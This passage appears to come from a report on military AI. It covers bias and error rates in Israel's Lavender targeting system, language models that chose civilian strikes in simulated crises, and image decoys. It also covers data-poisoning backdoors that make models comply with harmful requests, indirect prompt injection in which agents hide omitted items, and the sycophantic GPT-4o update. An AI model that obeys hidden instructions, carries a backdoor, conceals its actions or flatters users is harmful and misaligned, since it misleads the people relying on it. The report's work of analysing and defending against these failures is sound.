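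Later publications have added context more than new evidence about Lavender. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on the Mediterranean region, still relies on the 2024 reporting to describe the system. In *AI on the Frontline*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps (2025) cites concerns about bias and misidentification, and warns that commanders can't diagnose mistakes without reliable records. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 672* lists a 2025 New York Times report, based on accounts from Israeli and American officials, about a different AI technology that Israel used to search for a Hamas commander in late 2023. The report makes it more credible that Israel tried out new AI tools early in the war, but it does not confirm Lavender's error rate.

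In 2026, an Israeli colonel told Ynetnews, in *Seconds that save lives*, that everyone from headquarters to the soldier in the field now had "the same system with the same data". Sharing it presumably helps units work together, but could also spread a wrong entry to all of them.

### How bias gets into a score

A system that scores people can become biased against a group through its training labels, the features it uses and gaps in its data.

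A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data labelled some civil defence workers, who belong to a rescue service, as "Hamas operatives". The system would then learn to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy and give high scores to other people with similar patterns. Better software would not help, because it would only learn the wrong labels more exactly. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and warns that equally broad definitions in the training data would bias the scores.

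The same definition can distort the measured error rate. The staff who checked the sample reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran ministries and public services. Suppose they counted 90 of every 100 people as correct, but 10 of those 90 were civil servants with no military role. Only 80 would be fighters, so the error rate would be 20% rather than the 10% they measured.

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as "positive unlabeled learning". The developers have a list of known militants and a much larger population whose status they don't know. They train the system to estimate how likely a person with certain features, x, is to be on the list. If the list is a random sample containing a share c of all militants, then

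P(on the list | x) = c · P(militant | x)

If one in five militants is on the list, c is 0.2, and an estimate of 0.16 means an 80% chance (0.16 ÷ 0.2) that the person is a militant. But the formula fails if the list is not a random sample of militants. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the list probably included few of them, although Lavender's main task was to find them. A high score may then mean that someone resembles the militants Israel already knew about. An unknown fighter who rarely uses a phone could score low, and a civilian who coordinates rescue crews could score high.

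Gaps in training data can also endanger a military's own side. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) describes a hypothetical allied unit that drives Soviet-built T-72 tanks. In this scenario, a model trained on data that show these tanks only as enemy vehicles labels the allies hostile with 89% confidence. The article recommends making bias testing a condition of purchase.

Systems also use proxies, which are easily observed features that stand in for something hidden. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200 suggests raising a person's score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or for frequently changing phones or addresses. The book does not name Lavender, so it is not certain that Lavender uses these features. Suppose that in peacetime 40% of militants and 5% of civilians change phones every few months, making a change eight times as common among militants. In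 war, people lose their phones or give them to relatives, and the shares might rise to 75% and 60%. The ratio would then be only 1.25, but a system trained on peacetime data would still treat a new phone as strong evidence that someone is a militant.

### The threshold

The model scores people, and officers decide how high a score must be before they treat somebody as a target. B. said that officers lowered this threshold on days when they ran out of targets, because superiors kept demanding more. He said that with a lower threshold, the system began to mark civil defence staff and police as targets.

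Suppose that 10,000 people score above 90 and 1,000 of them are not militants, an error rate of 10%. Officers then lower the threshold to 80, which adds another 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 are not militants. The error rate for the whole list rises to 25% (5,000 ÷ 20,000). But if officers have already attacked the people who scored above 90, every new target comes from the added group, where the rate is 40%. Anyone who still relies on the original sample will think the rate is 10%.

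The additional errors in this example come from the decision to act on weaker evidence, not from a change in the model. The model's scores may even be well calibrated, with lower scores correctly indicating a lower chance that someone is a militant.

### What a 10% average can hide

Errors can also be concentrated in one group without changing the average. Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 people, including 80 civil defence workers.

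| Group | Marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defence workers | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 920 | 40 | 4.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Three out of four marked civil defence workers are not militants, but an officer who knows only the overall figure would expect nine out of ten to be militants.

The difference is even larger when measured as each civilian's risk of being wrongly marked. If the population contains 2,000 civil defence workers who are not militants, Lavender wrongly marks 3% of them (60 ÷ 2,000). If it also contains 400,000 other civilian men and the remaining 40 errors fall on them, the rate is 0.01%. A civil defence worker is then 300 times as likely to be marked by mistake, even though the system never uses his occupation as a feature, only his calling pattern.

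The staff could have found such a pattern just by sorting the errors in the sample they already had by occupation. A random sample of 300 of these marked people would contain about 30 errors, and about 18 of those would be civil defence workers, out of about 24 civil defence workers in the sample. This method would not work for very small groups, since a group with 10 members among the 1,000 would have only about three in the sample. It also requires checkers who count a rescue worker as an error. The investigation does not report whether anybody broke the results down by group.

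### Why checking for a man's voice missed most errors

B. said checking a target's sex was quick because it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. The army assumed there were no women in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so a female voice meant the system had made a mistake.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people were marked by mistake and that 10 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 10 women and leaves 90 mistakes among 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. Every militant passes the check, but so do 90% of the people marked by mistake, which makes passing it very weak evidence that someone is a militant.

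According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The check would catch a phone passed to a wife but not one passed to a brother. To catch both, the officer would have needed to find out who was using the phone, for example by comparing the user's voice with an earlier recording of the militant.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) gives as an example of bias the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. The check that a target was male did not go that far, because Lavender had already marked the person for other reasons. But the check corrected only mistakes about women and gave civilian men no protection.

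At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or 23 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. This would have been a large but feasible effort for a military at war, and staff could have begun with the people they planned to attack first. The officers said the quick check saved time. One thought it wasn't worth spending an intelligence officer's time on a junior militant.

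### What the commanders knew

According to the officers, the army measured the list's error rate at 10%, judged it acceptable and went ahead. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one of them said. If the officers are right, this was not a silent failure, because the commanders who approved the list already knew that one name in ten was wrong. This part of the case is then about how many civilians a military is willing to kill by mistake, and better software for detecting faults would not have changed that number.

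By these accounts, some people in the Israeli military knew where Lavender's errors fell. The source on the training team knew that the data included civil defence workers and objected, and B. knew who appeared on the lists when the threshold was lowered. An officer who was told only that the system was 90% accurate would not have known either fact, and so could have relied on its scores without knowing how they were biased.

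International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take all feasible precautions. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025) examined bias in autonomous weapons and in decision-support systems used for targeting. According to SIPRI, it drew on a February workshop whose participants included the Red Cross, Palantir, OpenAI and governments. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) argue that bias may affect compliance with all of these legal requirements, especially the duty of precaution. They think it will often appear in subtler ways than policy debates suggest.

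For example, a commander who learns that three out of four marked rescue workers are civilians could have an analyst review every rescue worker on the list. In the table above, that means 80 reviews, which could catch 60 of the 100 errors. A commander who knows only the 10% average would have to review all 1,000 people to find the same 60. Measuring bias can therefore make a precaution feasible, and it leaves a commander with less excuse for not taking that precaution.

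### Do language models treat regions differently?

Bias can also depend on where a war takes place. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested language models for this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each run 30 simulated crises, 10 each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Only the region changed. In each simulation, six copies of the same model led six unnamed countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on refugee camps, hospitals and other purely civilian targets.

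| Model | Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth |

A simulation allows up to 252 choices (6 × 14 × 3), so even Llama chose such strikes only about 1.4% of the time, but each such strike appears to violate the rule of distinction. The difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from either. Estimated deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these estimates on a few historical attacks for each kind of target and recommends using them only for comparisons.

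The region did not significantly affect the number of strikes on civilian targets, but it did affect the number on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Gemini attacked dual-use targets 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as often in Eastern Europe. Llama attacked them 1.48 times as often in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. These differences are not necessarily due to prejudice, since a war at sea may offer fewer reasons to attack targets on land, such as railway stations.

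The study is weak evidence that regional bias is absent. With only 10 simulations per model and region, a rise from two simulations with a civilian strike to five could easily be due to chance. Drinkall left the countries unnamed to isolate the effect of the region, so the test could not reveal a bias against a particular nationality or religion. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and no human officers played the same crises for comparison. Newer models have replaced all three models tested. The results do suggest that a military should test each model separately, because the choice of model mattered more than the region.

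### Could a measured system be less biased than analysts?

B. defended Lavender by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He and his colleagues had all lost people on 7 October. Grief, anger and prejudice can affect an analyst's judgement in ways that nobody records, and two analysts may judge the same file differently. Developers can test a model on thousands of past cases, count its errors for each group and correct them for every user at once.

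RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, but it found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. According to the NZ Herald, the IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. The statement, as quoted there, includes no figures.

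Emotion remained part of the process, even if Lavender's scores were consistent. People chose the labels, lowered the threshold and decided how many civilian deaths to allow in a strike. Another officer, D., thought the policy on civilian deaths had an element of revenge.

The 90% figure measures how often analysts agreed with Lavender, so it can't show that the system was less biased than they were. Analysts looked at the people Lavender had marked and decided which ones belonged to Hamas. If the analysts and the system both wrongly classified rescue workers as militants, those errors would be counted as correct identifications.

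A fair comparison needs several thousand people whose status investigators can establish from evidence not used by Lavender or the analysts, such as captured membership records. Investigators would divide these people at random into three groups. Analysts would judge the first group without Lavender and the second with it, and for the third the only human input would be the 20-second check. Investigators would then compare how many civilians each method marked when it found the same share of the militants, since any method can reduce its errors by naming fewer people. They would need separate results for rescue workers, police officers and militants' relatives. Captured records may be incomplete, so some apparent civilians would actually be militants, but this would affect all three methods about equally.

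The investigators would also have to consider how many people each method marks in practice. If analysts working by hand select 50 people and are wrong about 20% of them, they mark 10 people by mistake. Lavender could have half that error rate and still wrongly mark 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

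## Decoys, poisoned data and hidden instructions as ways to attack military AI

Lavender's marking of rescue workers and the chatbot's misidentification of a ship's cargo appear to have been accidents, but an enemy can cause such errors deliberately. It can change what a system's sensors detect, corrupt a model's training data, or hide instructions in text that a language model processes. The public evidence from war is about decoys and coverings, while the evidence for the other attacks comes from research and civilian products.

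### Tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that a US official had confirmed the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that find their targets by comparing images.

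The official was Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings. She was talking about software that searches imagery, and she gave no test results. The moderator had just brought up Russian tactics in Ukraine, but Moore did not mention Russia or missiles in her example. Her remarks therefore confirm only the narrower claim that tyres can confuse image recognition, not why Russia used them.

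The War Zone's explanation is still plausible. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets in the last part of the flight. Other observers thought the tyres might physically shield the aircraft from drones, and the tyres could serve both purposes. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. Paint cannot stop a drone, so the silhouettes suggest that Russia wanted to mislead a missile's computer or a human analyst using images. There appear to be no public figures on how many weapons missed a covered aircraft.

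### How a covering defeats image matching

An image-matching seeker consists of a camera in a weapon's nose and a computer that compares the camera's view with stored images of targets. Broadly, the computer picks out features such as edges and warm areas, scores how well they match a stored image, and accepts the target if the score is above a threshold.

For example, a stored outline of a bomber might consist of 100 points, of which the seeker's computer must find 70 to accept a match. It finds 90 on an uncovered aircraft. Tyres laid on the wings break up their straight edges and change the pattern of warm and cool surfaces, so the computer finds only 60 and rejects the match. The designers could lower the threshold to 55, but the seeker would then accept more objects that are not bombers, perhaps including a painted silhouette.

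A learned classifier can fail in much the same way if its training pictures contained no aircraft with tyres on their wings, even though it has no library of outlines. This resembles an accidental distribution shift, except that the enemy chose the change and can choose another. Moore complained that if retraining a model takes six months, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day.

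An analyst who relies on the search software would see no alert for the covered bomber and an ordinary alert for a convincing decoy, with no sign of an attack in either case.

Moore's remedy was to let users label new pictures and retrain the models themselves. About 100 companies had applied to supply software for this, and Central Command planned to test five products with users working without help from the companies' engineers. Another defence is to compare different kinds of evidence, because a painted bomber has no height and gives off no engine heat. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, made a similar point about American decoys. The War Zone quoted him as saying that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone by itself, and that a good decoy would have to imitate the real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity.

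### Adversarial examples in the laboratory and in the field

An adversarial input is any object, signal or text that an opponent makes to cause an AI system to err, so tyres can be one. Researchers often study a more precise kind, the adversarial example. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to a picture x. An adversarial example is an altered picture x + δ, where the change δ is too small for a person to notice but

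f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Such tiny changes can work because a picture has so many pixels. The classifier in the Maven section gave a picture a score of 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "truck". Suppose the picture has 100,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to any one of them shifts the gap between the two scores by 0.0001. If all the pixels are changed at random, most of the changes cancel out and the gap typically shifts by only about 0.03. But if every change is chosen to raise "truck" relative to "launcher", the gap shifts by 10, so "truck" leads by 7 and the operator sees it reported with over 99% confidence. Testing the classifier on noisy pictures would not reveal this weakness, because noise is random.

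In a 2014 laboratory experiment, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice. An image classifier had labelled the original "panda" with 58% confidence, but it labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

An attacker in the field has a harder task than Goodfellow's team, which had the classifier's weights and could set every pixel. The attacker can usually change only the object and must guess how the classifier works. The altered object must also fool the classifier from different angles and distances. Alex Miller, an Army technology official who spoke at the same event as Moore, noted that light bouncing off sand and moisture upsets optics in ways that laboratories do not reproduce. These disturbances can ruin a calculated pattern, but they have little effect on a layer of tyres because it is so large.

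The closest thing to a field result is the Ukrainian drone maker's estimate of how often ordinary camouflage, rather than a calculated pattern, defeats automatic targeting. Adversarial examples with imperceptible changes appear to be known only from research. Developers can defend against them by adding such images, correctly labelled, to the training data, though this works best against the kinds of change they anticipated.

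### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, can plant a backdoor in a model. Testers would probably notice if poisoning simply made the model less accurate, but a backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. If a certain kind of text always follows the trigger in the training data, training makes the model more likely to produce such text after the trigger and has little effect on its other output.

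Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion adjustable weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

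With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. In the standard set-up, the smallest models trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' data and 0.00016% of the largest models' data. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents (250 × 260 ÷ 12).

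An operator would notice gibberish immediately, but Souly and colleagues also planted a less obvious behaviour. They gave two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, additional training that included poisoned examples. When the trigger appeared, the models complied with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when Llama's clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Armed forces that adapt a commercial model with their own data therefore could not rely on adding clean examples to counteract a few poisoned ones.

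The study by Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a military system. Planting a more complicated behaviour, such as leaving one army unit out of every summary, might require many more. The researchers did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In another experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, though the researchers cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

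There appear to be no public reports of anyone poisoning a military model in wartime. Backdoors are hard to detect, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test can miss a backdoor because it measures how a model does on typical inputs, while the attacker decides when the trigger appears. For example, an image model might have a backdoor that makes it label any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a civilian truck. Testers give it 10,000 pictures of vehicles, and it labels 95% of them correctly, the same as a clean model. If one vehicle in a million carries such a mark, there is only about a 1% chance that the test includes one. Even if it does, the backdoor would add only one mistake to about 500 ordinary ones. In war, the enemy can paint the mark on every launcher, and a model that did well in testing would then show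 the analyst only civilian trucks.

Guessing the trigger is difficult too. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that looked like the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who guessed almost correctly could conclude there was no backdoor. The poisoned Llama model also performed about as well as a clean one on standard tests of general ability.

Defenders have some advantages, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Before training, they can record where each document came from and filter out suspicious ones. Afterwards they can search the model for triggers or train it further on clean data. They could also compare its answers with those of a second model trained on different data, since the two are unlikely to share a backdoor.

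However, Moore's remedy for decoys could make poisoning easier. If soldiers near the front can label pictures and retrain a model within days, more people can introduce false labels, by mistake or on purpose, and there is less time to check them. A command could have a second person review new labels and keep the previous version of the model for comparison.

### Instructions hidden in documents

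Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. When an AI agent summarises a document, the model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens. The software marks which part is which, and developers train the model to follow the user and treat the document only as information. But training doesn't guarantee this behaviour, so the model can sometimes follow an instruction in the document.

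Suppose an AI agent summarises 500 captured documents for an intelligence officer, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to leave out a certain bridge. If the attack works, the officer receives a fluent summary that does not mention the bridge and has no reason to look for it unless somebody else has reported it.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition to find attacks that conceal themselves in this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts, about 3%, succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and text in a marketing email causes the agent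 to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it off the list. The user sees an ordinary summary. The agent's log would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively.

The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation in advance and knew which action to cause. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

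### Success rates against models of 2026

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones are generally harder to attack. In its July 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives results for a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's work. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds on the first attempt and within 15 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
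|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate was lower, at 20%, presumably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but other developers and two government institutes helped build the benchmark. Claude had no additional safeguards in the tests, while the rival models may have had some.

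Anthropic cautions that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also used an automated attacker that improves with practice. In coding tasks, 0.56% of this attacker's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, however, it succeeded at least once in 13 of them. An enemy needs only one success, so the number of scenarios breached matters more than the success rate per attempt for a system that reads thousands of enemy documents.

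How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a coding test. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised this to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Developers had made considerable progress by July, when Opus 5 failed in only one of 14 scenarios (7%) in a comparable test.

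OpenAI reports similar progress in its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of 3.77% for hidden instructions against GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that this is not the probability of a real breach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the rate fell to 0.21% for Astra. However, OpenAI used the same automated attack method, GPT-Red, in both training and testing, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, an AI judge rated a much higher share of attacked runs as compromised, 19.6% on average. That average includes older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which a military might still be using if it approves new software slowly.

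### Defences against hidden instructions

In some of its products, Anthropic adds one program that looks for hidden instructions in incoming material before the model acts on it, and another that blocks dangerous actions. With both in place, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal because OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but if 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time.

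Blocking dangerous actions would not help the officer with the 500 captured documents, because an agent can leave a bridge out of its summary without sending a file or running a command. The incoming filter might catch the hidden instruction. If it doesn't, somebody has to check the summary against the documents, for example by searching them for every bridge in the area or reading a random sample. Limiting the agent's permissions is still useful, because an agent that can only read and summarise cannot send secrets to the enemy.

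Dziemian and colleagues cite many demonstrations of prompt injection against commercial products, but no successful wartime attack on a military system appears to be public. The tests used email, web pages and code rather than intelligence files. A military may be a more attractive target than most companies, because its enemy has a strong motive and knows that the military's analysts will read whatever the enemy leaves behind.

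### The Army's memo on its new command network

An enemy that can break into a military network may not need these methods, because it could alter the data or software directly. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (U.S. Army) links the platform to the Army's work on AI for command decisions. Anduril, a US maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

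On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed a memo that described "critical deficiencies" in its security. Pomerleau reported the memo for Breaking Defense in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, according to Stone's Reuters report. The Army also could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, published by Particle.news, reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no record of users' activity, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities.

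Chiulli warned that an adversary was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access". Chiulli was assessing a risk, not reporting a break-in, but without a record of activity the Army would have had difficulty finding out whether one had happened. A commander's screen would not have revealed that an intruder had changed a unit's position or deleted a warning.

The Army replied that it had mitigated the risks. Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said staff had resolved most problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, according to Reuters. Palantir's reply and the memo could both be true if the vulnerabilities were in other companies' applications. Prototypes are meant to expose such faults, and the Army's own review found these before the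 system went into wider use. But the assurances come from the organisations responsible for the system, and the coverage of their replies mentions no independent retest.

In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir as its partner, to lead work on NGC2's common data layer in the first major contract beyond the prototype (Breaking Defense, 2026). The award suggests that the Army was satisfied with the repairs. A stronger test would be to have outside specialists try to open files without permission and alter data, then check whether their actions appear in the new activity records.

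## Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025

A language model may omit a bridge from a summary because the officer who asked for the summary seemed to hope the bridge wasn't there. This is sycophancy, and it can happen without an enemy hiding an instruction in a document. The clearest case comes from a civilian chatbot, ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic version of it, after most of the company's own tests had gone well.

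### The release and the rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* three days later. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week.

OpenAI updated the model with further reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been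 limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one. The results suggested that these users liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company did not require models to pass a test for it before launch. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

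The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A more sycophantic model would therefore tend to do better in the tests.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As well as flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced the update in advance.

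The two accounts differ somewhat on the cause. In the first, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and called this an early assessment. Neither account includes a measurement of how sycophantic the model became, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI admitted that the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

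OpenAI discovered its mistake within three days because it could watch a huge number of people use the model. A developer whose model runs on a military network may not be able to see how people use it. According to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, Anthropic had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that planners had used them for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. A former senior military official who worked on AI in combat told Defense One that, in the rush, the Pentagon may not have set up any monitoring of how these tools affect their users.

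### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Thumbs-up buttons are one source of human feedback. Developers also pay people to compare pairs of answers, and they train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

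P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. Answer A agrees with it and answer B corrects it. Raters choose A 60% of the time, perhaps because they share the belief or because B sounds rude. The wrong answer then scores higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer next trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.41/β). A model that originally agreed half the time starts with odds of 1 to 1. With β = 1, it ends up agreeing 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, so the model agrees 98% of the time and almost never corrects the user, even though the raters only mildly preferred agreement.

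Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism mathematically. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They showed that, to a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They propose reducing the reward for agreement by a penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would leave the model agreeing half the time, but a much larger one could make it contradict users who are right.

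Hiring more raters would not solve the problem if they all prefer agreeable answers. Developers often judge the quality of ratings by checking whether raters agree with each other, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that such checks cannot remove a bias the raters share. The paper is about biases from shared working conditions, but the same reasoning applies to a shared preference for agreeable answers, and to people who review targets using the same database.

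### What the tests count as sycophantic

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely, partly because the tests count different things. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. Fanous and colleagues asked models medical and mathematical questions and then disagreed with the answers. Wang and colleagues included a mistaken opinion in the question, such as "I believe the answer is X". *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

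| What the test counts | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any sycophantic response to a medical or mathematical question | Those tested by Fanous and colleagues | 58.2% |
| Dropping a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagrees | The same | 14.7% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken belief that the user states | Seven model families | 63.7% on average (46.6% to 95.1%) |
| Matching the user's stated view on contested questions about language technology | GPT-5.4-mini | 71.7% |
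| Giving a wrong answer to a factual question under repeated pressure from the user | GPT-5.4-mini | 40.4% |

The first two rates come from the same study, so about three-quarters of what it counted as sycophancy did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The 71.7% also looks worse than it is, because if there are two possible views and half the users hold each, a model that ignored its users would still match them 50% of the time. Changing an answer after an officer objects isn't always sycophantic, since the officer may know something the model doesn't, but it is a problem when the model has no new evidence.

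Naveed and Fain also gave the same model different instructions. When they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, its error rate under pressure fell from 40.4% to 18.1%. When they told it to put agreement first, the rate rose to 91.3%. A military buyer could therefore reduce sycophancy by changing the system prompt, without retraining the model. But anyone who can edit the prompt could also make the model much more sycophantic, and the users might not see the change.

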